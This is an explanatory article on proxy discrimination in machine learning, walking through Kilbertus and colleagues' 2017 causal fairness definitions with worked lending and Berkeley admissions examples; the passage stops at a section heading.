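# Proxy discrimination and resolving variables: the causal fairness constraints of Kilbertus and colleagues

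## What is the difference between direct discrimination and discrimination through a proxy?

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning research that deals with discrimination in automated decisions, such as those in lending or hiring. A learning algorithm uses records of past cases to fit a function, the predictor (R), whose output makes or informs the decision. Some facts about people, such as race and gender, are protected attributes (A), meaning that decisions should not rest on them. But a protected attribute influences many other facts about a person, such as where they live and how much they earn, so a predictor that uses those facts may still depend on the attribute indirectly. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) proposed tracing the causal paths from the attribute to the decision and labeling some variables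 on those paths as resolving variables, through which the attribute's influence is acceptable, and others as proxies, through which it is not.

Suppose a bank uses each applicant's race in its formula and charges non-white applicants a higher interest rate. This is direct discrimination because race influences the rate with no other variable in between. Now suppose a second bank asks for applicants' postcodes but not their race, and charges more in neighbourhoods where mostly non-white families live. Applicants with the same salary and postcode pay the same rate whatever their race, so a check for direct discrimination would find none. Non-white applicants still pay more on average because the bank discriminates through postcode, which is a proxy (P) for race.

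Redlining is an old form of discrimination through a proxy. Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* defines it as refusing people credit because of where they live, even when they personally qualify. The US Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured mortgages, redlined from its first year, 1934. Its staff considered loans unsound in any neighbourhood where Black people lived or might come to live. Another federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, made colour-coded maps of mortgage risk in 239 cities, which FRED Blog's *Residential segregation and redlining* describes. However, Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) concludes that the FHA's redlining probably mattered far more than these maps. Congress outlawed racially motivated redlining in the Fair Housing Act of 1968.

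The FHA's officials chose neighbourhoods by race and said so in their manual. The Federal Reserve Board's definition accordingly classes redlining as unequal treatment because of race. A learning algorithm can produce the same pattern without anyone intending it. In *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, Kilbertus (2021) lists among recent examples Amazon's free same-day delivery, which at launch excluded predominantly black ZIP codes in some cities. He adds that in many of his examples outsiders do not know whether machine learning was involved.

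### Why deleting the attribute does not delete its influence

Leaving a protected attribute out of a predictor's inputs is called unawareness. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course book for Stanford's MS&E 125, describes it as the easiest check to carry out and the hardest to defend. Other features generally also encode the sensitive one, according to *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019). For example, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, note that an address often predicts race fairly accurately. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, describe a related problem, in which constraints between features obscure a decision's dependence on the protected one. If only women can tick a certain box on a form, a rule about that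 box depends on gender even if it doesn't mention gender.

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, use a linear model of loan rates that lets one calculate how much of the influence returns. Code race as A = +1 for white applicants and A = −1 for non-white ones, in equal numbers. Let X be the salary and P a score for the postcode, higher in wealthier neighbourhoods, both scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Past loan officers discriminated directly, so the rates in the training data, the label Y, follow

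Y = b − X − A,

where b is a base rate. At equal salary a non-white applicant paid 2 points more. Now the bank deletes race from its records and fits a new formula to the same rates by least squares. To keep things simple, assume that salary has no correlation with race or postcode, and that postcode has correlation r with race. The best-fitting formula is then

R = b − X − rP.

The officers did not use the postcode in their decisions, yet it now has a weight. White applicants have an average postcode score of r and non-white applicants of −r, so the average gap between the groups is 2r². With r = 0.6, the gap falls from 2 points to 0.72. With r = 0.9, it is still 1.62, so the deletion has achieved rather little. If the bank has many such features, r² becomes the share of the variation in race that they jointly explain, and adding another column cannot lower that share. For this reason, Grabowicz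 and colleagues warn about data-rich systems, which often find surprisingly accurate surrogates among variables that look legitimate.

The postcode gets its weight because of the labels. If the officers had set rates by salary alone, so that Y = b − X, the same fit would have given the postcode a weight of zero. The past rates still depend on race after the bank has deleted the race column, and the postcode is the best remaining way to reproduce them.

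Removing the postcode as well can discard useful information, because a postcode is seldom only a proxy. Grabowicz, Takatsu and Lafuerza (2019), in *Supervised learning algorithms resilient to discriminatory data perturbations*, note that it may hold a little real information about an applicant's wealth. Removing it may also fail to prevent discrimination, and explaining why requires some account of what causes what.

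### Causal graphs, structural equations and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects and no cycles. In the lending case, an arrow runs from race to postcode (A → P), because segregation and past discrimination influence where families live. Another runs from race to salary (A → X), because employers may pay by race, and a third from postcode to salary (P → X), because the neighbourhood affects which schools and jobs are within reach. Salary was independent of race in the simple calculation, but here it is not. The predictor R has an arrow coming in from each input the bank uses and none going out.

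A directed path is a route through the graph that follows the arrows. If the bank uses both postcode and salary, three directed paths lead from race to the predictor: A → P → R, A → X → R and A → P → X → R. If it also uses race, there is a fourth, the single arrow A → R. Direct discrimination is influence along that arrow. Kilbertus and colleagues say that a variable blocks a directed path when it lies on the path between the two ends. The postcode therefore blocks A → P → R and A → P → X → R but not A → X → R. The term can mislead, because it refers only to position, and race can still influence the predictor along a path that the postcode blocks.

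The graph shows which variables influence which, and structural equations add how strongly. Each variable gets an equation with its direct causes on the right-hand side, plus a noise term (N) for everything else that affects it. Some invented numbers for the lending case:

P = 0.6A + N_P

X = 0.5A + 0.4P + N_X

R = λ_P P + λ_X X

The noise terms have mean zero and are independent of race and of each other. N_P is scaled so that P still has a standard deviation of 1, which makes the correlation between race and postcode 0.6, as before. R is now a credit score, with higher values better for the applicant, and the bank chooses the weights λ_P and λ_X. The equations are assignments, so we can compute a person's postcode, then salary, then score from their race and noise terms.

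In a linear model like this one, the influence along a path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows. If a bank drops both race and postcode and scores people by salary alone, then λ_P = 0 and λ_X = 1. Race still affects the score by 0.5 along A → X → R and by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 along A → P → X → R. About a third of the total influence of 0.74 still passes through postcode, because dropping postcode from the inputs removes only the arrow P → R.

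An intervention, written do(P = p), sets a variable to a value from outside. It cuts every arrow into P in the graph and replaces the whole equation for P with P = p, leaving the other equations alone. Conditioning on P = p instead selects the people in the records who live in a postcode with score p. The two can give different answers. Intervening to raise the postcode score by one unit raises the average salary by 0.4, the coefficient on P → X, but a straight line fitted to the records has a slope of 0.7. The extra 0.3 arises because people in high-scoring postcodes are more often white (0.6) and employers pay white people more wherever they live (0.5). Race is a common cause of postcode and salary, so conditioning mixes its effect with that of the neighbourhood. Loftus and colleagues derive the general result that when two variables share a cause, the coefficients of that cause appear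 in the conditional average but not in the interventional one.

A predictor discriminates through a proxy such as the postcode if intervening to set people's postcodes to a different value would change the distribution of its scores. This test is broader than sending a bank two applications that differ only in the address, which tests only the arrow P → R and which the salary-only bank would pass. The intervention is more like moving the applicant to another neighbourhood and letting their salary change as a result. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) singles out this feature of the 2017 approach, which counts the proxy's downstream effects on other inputs as well as its isolated effect on the prediction.

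### Criteria that depend only on the data

When Kilbertus and his colleagues wrote their paper, most fairness criteria in use did not involve a causal graph. Demographic parity requires the predictor to be statistically independent of the protected attribute, so that scores have the same distribution in every group. Equalized odds requires this independence among people with the same actual outcome. In lending, for example, it must hold separately among borrowers who repay their loans and among those who default.

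Both depend only on the joint distribution of the data, which is how often each combination of attribute, features, outcome and prediction occurs. Kilbertus and colleagues call such criteria observational. They are convenient because a bank can check them against its own files without defending a theory of why its applicants earn what they earn.

The weakness is that different causal stories can produce the same data. In the example of the bank that scores by salary alone, neighbourhood affected salary (P → X). The arrow could instead run the other way, with salary determining which neighbourhood a person can afford (X → P). If the noise is normally distributed, the second story can reproduce the joint distribution of race, postcode and salary exactly, given suitable coefficients. If repayment also depends on those three variables in the same way in both stories, demographic parity and equalized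 odds give the same results. But moving people to another neighbourhood changes their scores only if neighbourhood affects salary. The bank therefore discriminates through the postcode only in the first story, and no amount of data of this kind would show which story is true.

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro had made a similar observation in their 2016 paper proposing equalized odds. They constructed two scenarios that have identical joint distributions but intuitively call for different social interpretations. They didn't give a formal account of the difference, and the 2017 paper, which Hardt co-wrote, started from that gap.

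### The question of the 2017 paper

The other five authors are Niki Kilbertus, Mateo Rojas-Carulla, Giambattista Parascandolo, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf, all then at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2017, then called NIPS. Kilbertus and colleagues ask which causal routes from A to R are acceptable, given an assumed model of how the data came about, instead of searching for the one right statistical criterion.

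People have to decide which variables to label as resolving and which as proxies. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way they accept as non-discriminatory, and a proxy is one that the attribute influences and that they think should not affect the prediction. They cannot determine either label from the data alone, and the right label for a variable may depend on the setting. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (2019) gives the example of physical strength, which might count as resolving when an employer hires for physical work but not otherwise.

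"Unresolving variable" is a later reader's phrase for what Kilbertus and colleagues call a non-resolving variable, which is any variable without the resolving label, whether or not it is also labelled a proxy. A variable can therefore be neither resolving nor a proxy, as the salary may well be in the lending graph. Later accounts sometimes blur this. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), for instance, calls effects through resolving variables "resolved" and effects through proxies "unresolved", so readers could easily assume that every variable is either resolving or a proxy.

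The meaning of "proxy" is more contested. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, surveys earlier uses and finds that they are variously based on statistical dependence, causal effects and intentions. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) also uses the name "redlining variable", for a variable so closely correlated with the attribute that using it has almost the same impact as using the attribute itself. Kilbertus and colleagues expect a significant correlation in practice, but they formally require only that the proxy be a descendant of A, meaning that some directed path leads from A to it. This excludes a case that *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* draws as a separate graph, where attribute and proxy are associated only because they share a cause. For example, if race and postcode both depended on the family a person is born into, with no arrow between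 them, deleting the race column would still give the postcode the weight −r, because least squares depends on the correlation whatever its source, but the postcode would not be a proxy in the 2017 sense.

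## Which influences of a protected attribute count as discrimination?

In the autumn of 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. There were 8,442 male and 4,321 female applicants, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, so a gap of nine points is very unlikely to be chance. But each department made its own decisions, and the gap mostly disappears when one looks at departments separately. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives these figures for the six largest:

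| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |
| All six | 30% | 45% | 1,835 | 2,691 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. Their overall rate was lower because of where they applied. About half of the men chose departments A or B, which admitted most of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. To remove the effect of that difference, one can average the departments' admission rates for each sex, weighting each department by its total number of applicants of both sexes. In the University of Pennsylvania's calculation, this gives 39% for men and 43% for women.

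In a causal graph of these admissions, gender (A) influences department choice (E), which influences the decision (R). Gender may also influence the decision directly (A → R). Kilbertus and colleagues follow a commentary by the computer scientist Judea Pearl in treating department choice as a resolving variable, so only the direct influence would count as discrimination.

Not everyone would accept that label. Loftus and colleagues point out that Peter Bickel and his co-authors, the statisticians who first analysed the Berkeley data, concluded that socialisation and education steer women towards fields that are more crowded, less well funded and worse for later employment. Kilbertus concedes in his thesis that counting only direct effects as discriminatory is a strong normative claim, since some departments may have had discriminatory policies or been hostile to women. The same figures are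 compatible with either view of department choice.

### The skeptic's criterion

Under Definition 1 of the 2017 paper, a variable V exhibits unresolved discrimination if V is not resolving and a directed path runs from the protected attribute A to V that no resolving variable blocks. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the skeptic viewpoint. A skeptic objects to every path from the attribute to the decision unless a resolving variable justifies it. Without the exemption for resolving variables, department choice (E) would count as discriminatory, because A affects it directly through the arrow A → E. Kilbertus gives the example of an employer who may not discriminate by country of origin but may still require certain language skills, even though these often depend on origin.

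The definition applies to any variable V, so one can apply it to the features before building a predictor. A predictor that uses only features free of unresolved discrimination is also free of it, because every path from A to the predictor passes through one of its inputs, and either that input is resolving or a resolving variable blocks the path before it reaches that input.

Two special cases of the definition are causal counterparts of the observational criteria. If nobody labels any variable as resolving, the definition rules out every directed path from the protected attribute A to the prediction R, which corresponds to demographic parity. The two criteria differ because R can still be correlated with A when A and R share a cause. If the actual outcome Y is the only resolving variable, A may affect R only through Y, which corresponds to equalized odds.

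Definition 1 gives a yes-or-no answer and does not measure the size of the influence. Others have turned the same idea into a test on outcomes. Chockler and Halpern (2021) hold fixed the resolving variables, which they call "allowed," and check whether changing the sensitive variables changes the bank's decision. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* describes a similar notion, justifiable fairness, which compares the groups after setting the permitted variables by intervention. A predictor satisfies justifiable fairness if every directed path from A to R goes through a permitted variable.

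### The benevolent criterion

Kilbertus and colleagues also describe the opposite presumption, which they call the benevolent viewpoint, where any path from A to R is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. They offer this view because a protected attribute may influence a person's life in complicated ways, and ruling out everything except a few approved features can be too restrictive. Under Definition 2, a variable V exhibits potential proxy discrimination if V is not itself a proxy and there is a directed path from A to V that a proxy blocks.

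The word "potential" is there because influences along different paths can cancel. The salary-only bank in the lending example lets the postcode affect the score through salary. If it also gave the postcode a direct weight of the opposite sign, the two influences could add up to nothing, although both paths would still be in the graph. Definition 3 therefore concerns the total effect. A predictor exhibits no proxy discrimination based on P if, for all values p and p′,

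P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)).

The P before each bracket stands for probability, and the P inside is the proxy. The salary-only bank fails because its scores rise when everyone's postcode score rises.

Whether a bank can pass just by dropping the proxy depends on the causal graph. Dropping it is enough if no directed path leads from the proxy to any of the features still in use, because intervening on the proxy then cannot change the prediction. This is plausibly true of a name on a job application, since changing the name does not change the applicant's degree, but a postcode does affect other features.

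The intervention in Definition 3 tests for proxy discrimination but does not remove it. If a candidate's hobby is a proxy for gender, an employer who favours mechanical hobbies fails the test, because they would hire more people if everyone were given a mechanical hobby. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* treats the intervention as a remedy. It draws a hiring graph with this proxy, redraws it after an intervention on the hobby, and describes the second graph as free of proxy discrimination because the arrow from gender to hobby has gone. Removing that arrow does not change the employer's preference for mechanical hobbies, so the employer still fails Definition 3.

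### How the two criteria judge the same path

The table shows what each criterion implies when the listed path is the only one from race to the credit score. If each arrow stands for a real effect, potential and actual proxy discrimination coincide in these cases, because there is no second path to cancel the effect of the first.

| Path | Lending example | Unresolved discrimination | Proxy discrimination |
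|---|---|---|---|
| A → R | The bank uses race | Yes | No |
| A → E → R | The bank uses salary, labelled resolving | No | No |
| A → P → R | The bank uses postcode, labelled a proxy | Yes | Yes |
| A → X → R | The bank uses salary, with no label | Yes | No |
| A → P → E → R | Postcode affects salary, and the bank uses salary, labelled resolving | No | Yes |

In the first row, a bank that sets its rates by race alone commits no proxy discrimination, because moving its customers to other neighbourhoods would not change their race or their rates. Race cannot be labelled a proxy for itself to fix this, because a proxy has to be a descendant of A. The problem does not arise in Kilbertus and colleagues' own example, where the predictor takes only the proxy and one other feature as inputs. In general, anyone who relies on the benevolent criterion has to forbid the direct use of race separately.

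The two presumptions matter most for the unlabelled salary in the fourth row. Nobody has judged it either way, so the skeptic objects to it and the benevolent observer does not.

On the last path the criteria conflict in the other direction. People who call salary resolving accept any influence of race that reaches the bank through salary, including the part that comes from segregated neighbourhoods. If they also call the postcode a proxy, they object to that same part, because they object to any effect of the postcode, even one that passes through salary. Both labels can seem reasonable, and the definitions don't specify which takes precedence. Each criterion is stricter than the other on some path, so passing one does not guarantee passing the other, and someone who insisted on both would accept only A → E → R.

 

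Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that one could treat the problem more fully by using path-specific effects to judge whether each path into R is legitimate. They consider this tedious in practice and expect labels on variables to cover most relevant cases.

### Why data alone cannot show unresolved discrimination

The lending example showed that we may not be able to tell from data whether a predictor discriminates through a proxy. Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper is a similar result for unresolved discrimination. It concerns the Bayes optimal predictor, which is the most accurate one possible given the joint distribution of the attribute, the features and the outcome. Even if we know that distribution exactly and have agreed which features are resolving, no observational criterion can determine in general whether this predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination.

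The proof consists of two graphs that produce the same data but require different verdicts. Hardt, Price and Srebro had used the same pair in 2016. In both graphs, A and Y take the values +1 and −1, and A is equally likely to be either. N is normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

In the first graph, the feature X1 is a cause of the outcome:

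X1 = A + 1 + N with probability σ(2A), otherwise A − 1 + N

Y = +1 with probability σ(2X1), otherwise −1

X2 = X1 − A

In the second graph, the attribute affects the outcome directly, the outcome shapes X2, and X1 is just X2 with the attribute added:

Y = +1 with probability σ(2A), otherwise −1

X2 = Y + N

X1 = A + X2

In the first graph, Y depends on the other variables only through X1, and the probability that Y = +1 rises with X1. The optimal predictor is therefore the score R = X1.

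In the second graph, X1 adds no information about Y once we know A and X2, so the best score uses only those two. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that Y = +1 are the sum of a term for A and a term for X2. The first is log(σ(2A)/σ(−2A)), which equals 2A. The second is the log of the ratio between a normal density centred on +1 and one centred on −1, which equals 2X2. The probability that Y = +1 is therefore σ(2(A + X2)), and the best score is R = A + X2, which equals X1.

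The two graphs have the same joint distribution. In both, R equals X1 and X2 equals X1 − A, so we only need to compare A, X1 and Y. The distribution of A is the same by construction. In the second graph X1 = A + Y + N, which is centred on A + 1 with probability σ(2A) and on A − 1 otherwise, as in the first graph. The probability that Y = +1 given A and X1 is σ(2X1) in the first graph and σ(2(A + X2)) in the second, which are equal because X1 = A + X2.

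If we label X1 as resolving, it blocks the only path from A to R in the first graph, A → X1 → R. In the second graph, A influences R along A → R and A → Y → X2 → R, and neither path contains a resolving variable. So only the second predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination, but no criterion that depends only on the joint distribution can distinguish the two predictors.

The theorem also covers the most accurate predictor that satisfies equalized odds, which is R = X2 in both graphs. If Y is the resolving variable instead of X1, the only path from A to R in the second graph is A → Y → X2 → R, which Y blocks. In the first graph, A still reaches R through A → X2 → R.

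The proof supports only a limited conclusion, because its result for the second graph depends on treating A and X2 as the predictor's inputs. The same scores could be computed from X1 alone, and then X1, as a resolving variable, would block every path. So two predictors that give everyone identical scores can be classified differently under Definition 1.

The other limitation is that the example requires influences to cancel exactly. In the first graph, X2 depends directly on A but is independent of A among people with the same outcome, because the influences cancel. Researchers who infer graphs from data usually rule out such cancellations by assuming faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph. Kilbertus and colleagues note that unresolved discrimination can be determined from data under suitable conditions, and that this pair of graphs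 violates faithfulness. They reply that such violations are not pathological, since anyone who designs a predictor to cancel an influence creates one on purpose. The lending example needs no cancellation, because reversing the arrow between postcode and salary can leave the data unchanged.

### Why intervene on a name and not on race

Definition 3 involves setting the value of the proxy rather than the protected attribute. Kilbertus and colleagues chose this because it is hard to say what an intervention on race or gender would be, especially for one individual, and because nobody can assign either at random in a trial. Names, visual features and the languages people speak at home are easier to intervene on. The choice is also practical, because organisations often have only imperfect measurements of the protected attribute.

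Kilbertus illustrates the difficulty with the example of an employer who rejects a pregnant woman's job application. To ask what would have happened if she had been a man, we must decide whether we mean someone born male or someone the recruiter takes for a man, and whether he would still be pregnant. Changing the name on an application raises no such puzzles. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan did this in a randomized study from 2004 and found that applications with white-sounding names received considerably more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names.

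*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* agrees that an intervention on a proxy is easier to make sense of, but such an intervention also answers a narrower question. Randomizing names shows how recruiters react to names, and leaves out any discrimination that applicants met earlier, at school or in previous jobs. Some proxies are also harder to change than others. A researcher can swap names in an afternoon, but moving families to other neighbourhoods and measuring the effect on their salaries would take years.

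The skeptic's criterion does not share this advantage. Definition 1 mentions no intervention, but it depends on the arrows that leave A, and those arrows mean little unless we can say what it would be for A to be different. When Kilbertus and colleagues turn the skeptic's view into a condition on a predictor, they require the scores to stay the same under interventions on A. They add that intervening on A is equivalent to conditioning on A if nothing in the graph causes A, so the analyst doesn't have to perform the intervention but still has to assume the graph.

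### Two variants of proxy discrimination

Definition 4 of the paper contains two variants. A predictor exhibits no individual proxy discrimination if, for all x, p and p′,

P(R | do(P = p), X = x) = P(R | do(P = p′), X = x).

It exhibits no proxy discrimination in expectation if, for all p and p′,

E[R | do(P = p)] = E[R | do(P = p′)].

The version in expectation is weaker than Definition 3 because it compares only averages. Suppose a bank gives everyone in one neighbourhood a score of 0, and in another gives a random half of the residents +1 and the rest −1. The average is 0 in both places, so the bank passes, although residents of the second neighbourhood face more uncertainty. Kilbertus and colleagues adapted this variant from a 2010 proposal by Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer, who compared the average outcomes of existing groups. Comparing existing groups is conditioning, which in the lending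 model gives a slope of 0.7 for the salary-only score instead of 0.4.

Neither the individual variant nor Definition 3 implies the other. If the score depends only on postcode and salary, then changing the postcode while holding salary fixed tests only the arrow P → R. The salary-only bank passes this test but fails Definition 3. A bank that uses the score R = X − 0.4P satisfies Definition 3, because the direct weight on the postcode exactly offsets its effect through salary. It fails the individual test, because when two applicants have the same salary, the one from the poorer neighbourhood gets the higher score. A lender has to choose which of the two criteria it regards as equal treatment.

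The name "individual" is also somewhat too strong, because people who have the same salary after the intervention may differ in everything the bank does not observe, as Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge. Loftus and colleagues make the same criticism of conditions that fix X while varying the protected attribute. If X depends on the attribute, no single person would keep the same X as the attribute changed, so these conditions compare different people who happen to have the same X.

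### Equal distributions and unequal treatment

Loftus and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that a predictor can treat every individual differently depending on their group and still give both groups the same distribution of outcomes. In their example, A is 0 or 1, and each person has a background characteristic U that is also 0 or 1 with equal probability. The prediction equals A if U = 1, and 1 − A if U = 0:

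| | Person with U = 0 | Person with U = 1 | Share with R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(A = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| do(A = 1) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Half of the population gets the favourable prediction whichever value we assign to A, but every person would get the opposite prediction if their race were different.

The constraint they attribute to the 2017 paper is P(R | do(A = a)) = P(R | do(A = a′)), which intervenes on the attribute itself. Definition 3 uses do(P = p) instead, and avoiding interventions on A was one reason for introducing proxies. The objection still holds under Definition 3. If neighbourhood replaces race in the table, moving everyone from one neighbourhood to the other reverses each person's decision but leaves the approval rate at one half, so there is no proxy discrimination by that definition.

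The definitions that refer only to paths do better here. A skeptic would notice the arrow A → R in the original example. The version with neighbourhoods exhibits potential proxy discrimination because the path through the proxy is in the graph whether or not its effects average out. The problem comes from comparing distributions, where one person's gain can offset another's loss.

It also cannot arise in a linear model like the lending one. Changing the postcode in that model adds the same amount to everybody's score, so the distribution stays the same only if that amount is zero, in which case no individual's score changes. The objection matters for predictors and populations in which the proxy helps some people and harms others.

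### Counterfactual fairness

The alternative that Loftus and colleagues prefer is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed at the same 2017 conference. A decision is fair to a person, on this view, if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Write R(a′) for the prediction someone would have received with attribute a′. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every x, r, a and a′,

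P(R(a) = r | X = x, A = a) = P(R(a′) = r | X = x, A = a).

X stands for all of the person's other observed features. Both sides concern people with the same actual features and attribute a, and only the right-hand side involves a hypothetical change.

We can compute R(a′) in three steps for a non-white applicant (A = −1) in the lending model who has a postcode score of −1 and a salary of −0.5. First, we find the noise terms that must have produced these values: N_P = −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, and N_X = −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.4. Second, we set A to +1 and keep the noise terms. Third, we recompute everything else. The postcode score becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the salary becomes 0.5 + 0.08 + 0.4 = 0.98. The salary-only bank would have given this applicant a score of 0.98 instead of −0.5, so it is not counterfactually fair.

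The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to base predictions only on variables that are not descendants of A, which can include noise terms like N_X. To do this, a predictor sometimes has to use the protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer who wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and are more likely to prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than others. An insurer who looks only at the colour of the car will overcharge people of that race. In a linear model, an insurer who uses both colour and race can work out how much of the preference for red is due to aggression and charge only for that.

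Counterfactual fairness in this basic form makes no exception for resolving variables, so a decision that depended on gender only through department choice would count as unfair. In that respect it is closest to the skeptic's criterion with nothing labelled resolving, except that it permits influences that cancel for each individual. Kusner and colleagues accept that path-specific versions may be preferable in some situations. Loftus and colleagues observe that cancelling the whole effect of A with a linear constraint also yields counterfactual fairness, if one believes the equations describe real mechanisms.

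Kilbertus and colleagues knew of this proposal but chose not to base theirs on it. They call modelling counterfactuals for each individual delicate, and add that even the effect of race on a whole group is difficult to determine. Kilbertus later gave the further reason that there is usually no data to train or check such a model, because nobody ever observes the counterfactual outcome.

The two-valued example supports their caution as well as the objection. Suppose the predictor reports some feature X, and half of the people have X = 1 whichever value of A we assign. X might reverse for everyone when A changes, as in the table, or X might equal U, so that A affects nobody's X. Even an ideal experiment that assigned A at random would give the same result in both cases, because we would observe each person under only one value of A. Loftus and colleagues grant that counterfactual claims rest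 on assumptions that data cannot test. They defend such claims on the grounds that people usually understand fairness as something owed to individuals, and that writing the assumptions down at least exposes them to criticism.

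## How does a constraint remove the forbidden influence?

The bank that scores people by salary alone still discriminates through the postcode, because the postcode influences salary. It could stop using salary too, but it would then lose information about applicants' ability to repay. To keep that information, Kilbertus and colleagues give the predictor the postcode again and choose its weight so that the postcode's direct influence on the score offsets its influence through salary. The equation that sets this weight is a non-discrimination constraint.

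Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that, in the linear case, their approach resembles heuristics already used in regression analysis. For example, Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method for eliminating proxy effects from models that set prices or decide eligibility. They wanted to avoid the loss of accuracy from banning contentious variables, such as zip codes, outright. The 2017 paper adds a causal graph, which determines how much of the proxy's influence to cancel.

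Proposition 1 of the paper covers proxies like the name on a job application, which the predictor only has to ignore because there is no further influence to cancel. The rest of the procedure cancels the influence of proxies like the postcode.

### The four steps

Proposition 2 describes how to find the constraint. The analyst must already know the structural equations, which for the lending graph are

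P = α_P A + N_P

X = α_X A + βP + N_X

R = λ_P P + λ_X X

The coefficients α_P, α_X and β describe how race and neighbourhood affect people, and the bank cannot change them. It can only choose the weights λ_P and λ_X.

First, the analyst intervenes on the proxy by replacing its equation with P = p, which cuts the arrow from race to postcode.

Second, they substitute the other equations into the predictor until it contains only root variables, which are variables that nothing else in the graph causes. After the intervention these are p, A and N_X:

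R = λ_P p + λ_X (α_X A + βp + N_X) = (λ_P + λ_X β)p + λ_X (α_X A + N_X)

The intervention has to come first because, without it, the analyst would also have to substitute α_P A + N_P for P, and the effect of the neighbourhood would be combined with the effect of race.

Third, they require the distribution of R to be the same for every p, as Definition 3 demands. The term λ_X (α_X A + N_X) does not contain p, so its distribution never changes. Raising p by one unit therefore moves everybody's score by λ_P + λ_X β, and the distribution stays where it is only if that sum is zero. The constraint is

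λ_P = −λ_X β.

Fourth, the bank fits the predictor to its training data under this constraint. Substituting for λ_P gives

R = λ_X (X − βP),

so the bank has one weight left to choose, and it picks the value that predicts best.

The quantity X − βP is the applicant's salary minus the part that comes from the neighbourhood. It equals α_X A + N_X, so it still contains the direct effect of race on salary. This is intentional, because the benevolent criterion rules out only influence through a proxy. If β is zero, the constraint reduces to λ_P = 0, as in Proposition 1.

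When there are several features, the postcode has a total effect on each one (β₁, β₂ and so on), counted along all directed paths from P to that feature. The same derivation gives λ_P + λ₁β₁ + λ₂β₂ + … = 0. This is a single equation, so many combinations of weights satisfy it.

### A worked example

Rounder numbers than before make the arithmetic easier to check. Let A, N_P and N_X be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

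P = A + N_P

X = A + 0.5P + N_X

Y = X + P

Y is the score that loan officers gave in the past, when they counted both salary and postcode in an applicant's favour. A is normally distributed, which is unrealistic for race but makes the average of X at each value of P a linear function of P. The results below would be the same with two equally sized groups coded +1 and −1, as long as the bank used linear fits throughout.

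In terms of the root variables,

X = 1.5A + 0.5N_P + N_X

Y = 2.5A + 1.5N_P + N_X

Because the three roots are independent and have variance 1, the mean squared error of any linear predictor is the sum of the squared differences between its coefficients and those of Y. A predictor that gives everyone the average score has an error of 2.5² + 1.5² + 1² = 9.5.

Since β = 0.5, the constrained predictor has the form λ(X − 0.5P), which equals λ(A + N_X). Its error is

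(2.5 − λ)² + 1.5² + (1 − λ)²,

which is smallest when λ is halfway between 2.5 and 1. That gives R = 1.75(X − 0.5P), or 1.75X − 0.875P, with an error of 3.375.

The table compares this with three alternatives. The third column shows how much each person's score would change if an intervention raised their postcode score by one unit. The fourth shows how much average scores differ between existing neighbourhoods whose postcode scores are one unit apart.

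| Predictor | Formula | Change under do(P) | Difference between neighbourhoods | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | X + P | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Postcode left out | 1.57X | 0.79 | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Postcode regressed out of salary | X − P | −0.5 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Constrained | 1.75(X − 0.5P) | 0 | 0.875 | 3.375 |

Leaving the postcode out removes only about half of its influence, because the weight on salary rises from 1 to 1.57 and salary depends on the neighbourhood. The constraint removes all of the influence and raises the weight on salary further, to 1.75, but the error is four times as large.

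The errors measure how far the predictions are from the officers' decisions, and the officers used the postcode. A predictor with zero error would therefore reproduce their discrimination exactly. Part of the 3.375 comes from removing an influence the bank did not want, but the bank may also lose accuracy it did want if neighbourhood helps to predict repayment.

The constrained scores still differ between neighbourhoods by 0.875 per unit. This difference does not imply proxy discrimination, because it comes from the direct effect of race on salary. Moving an applicant to a different neighbourhood would not change their score.

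### Why regressing the postcode out of salary overcorrects

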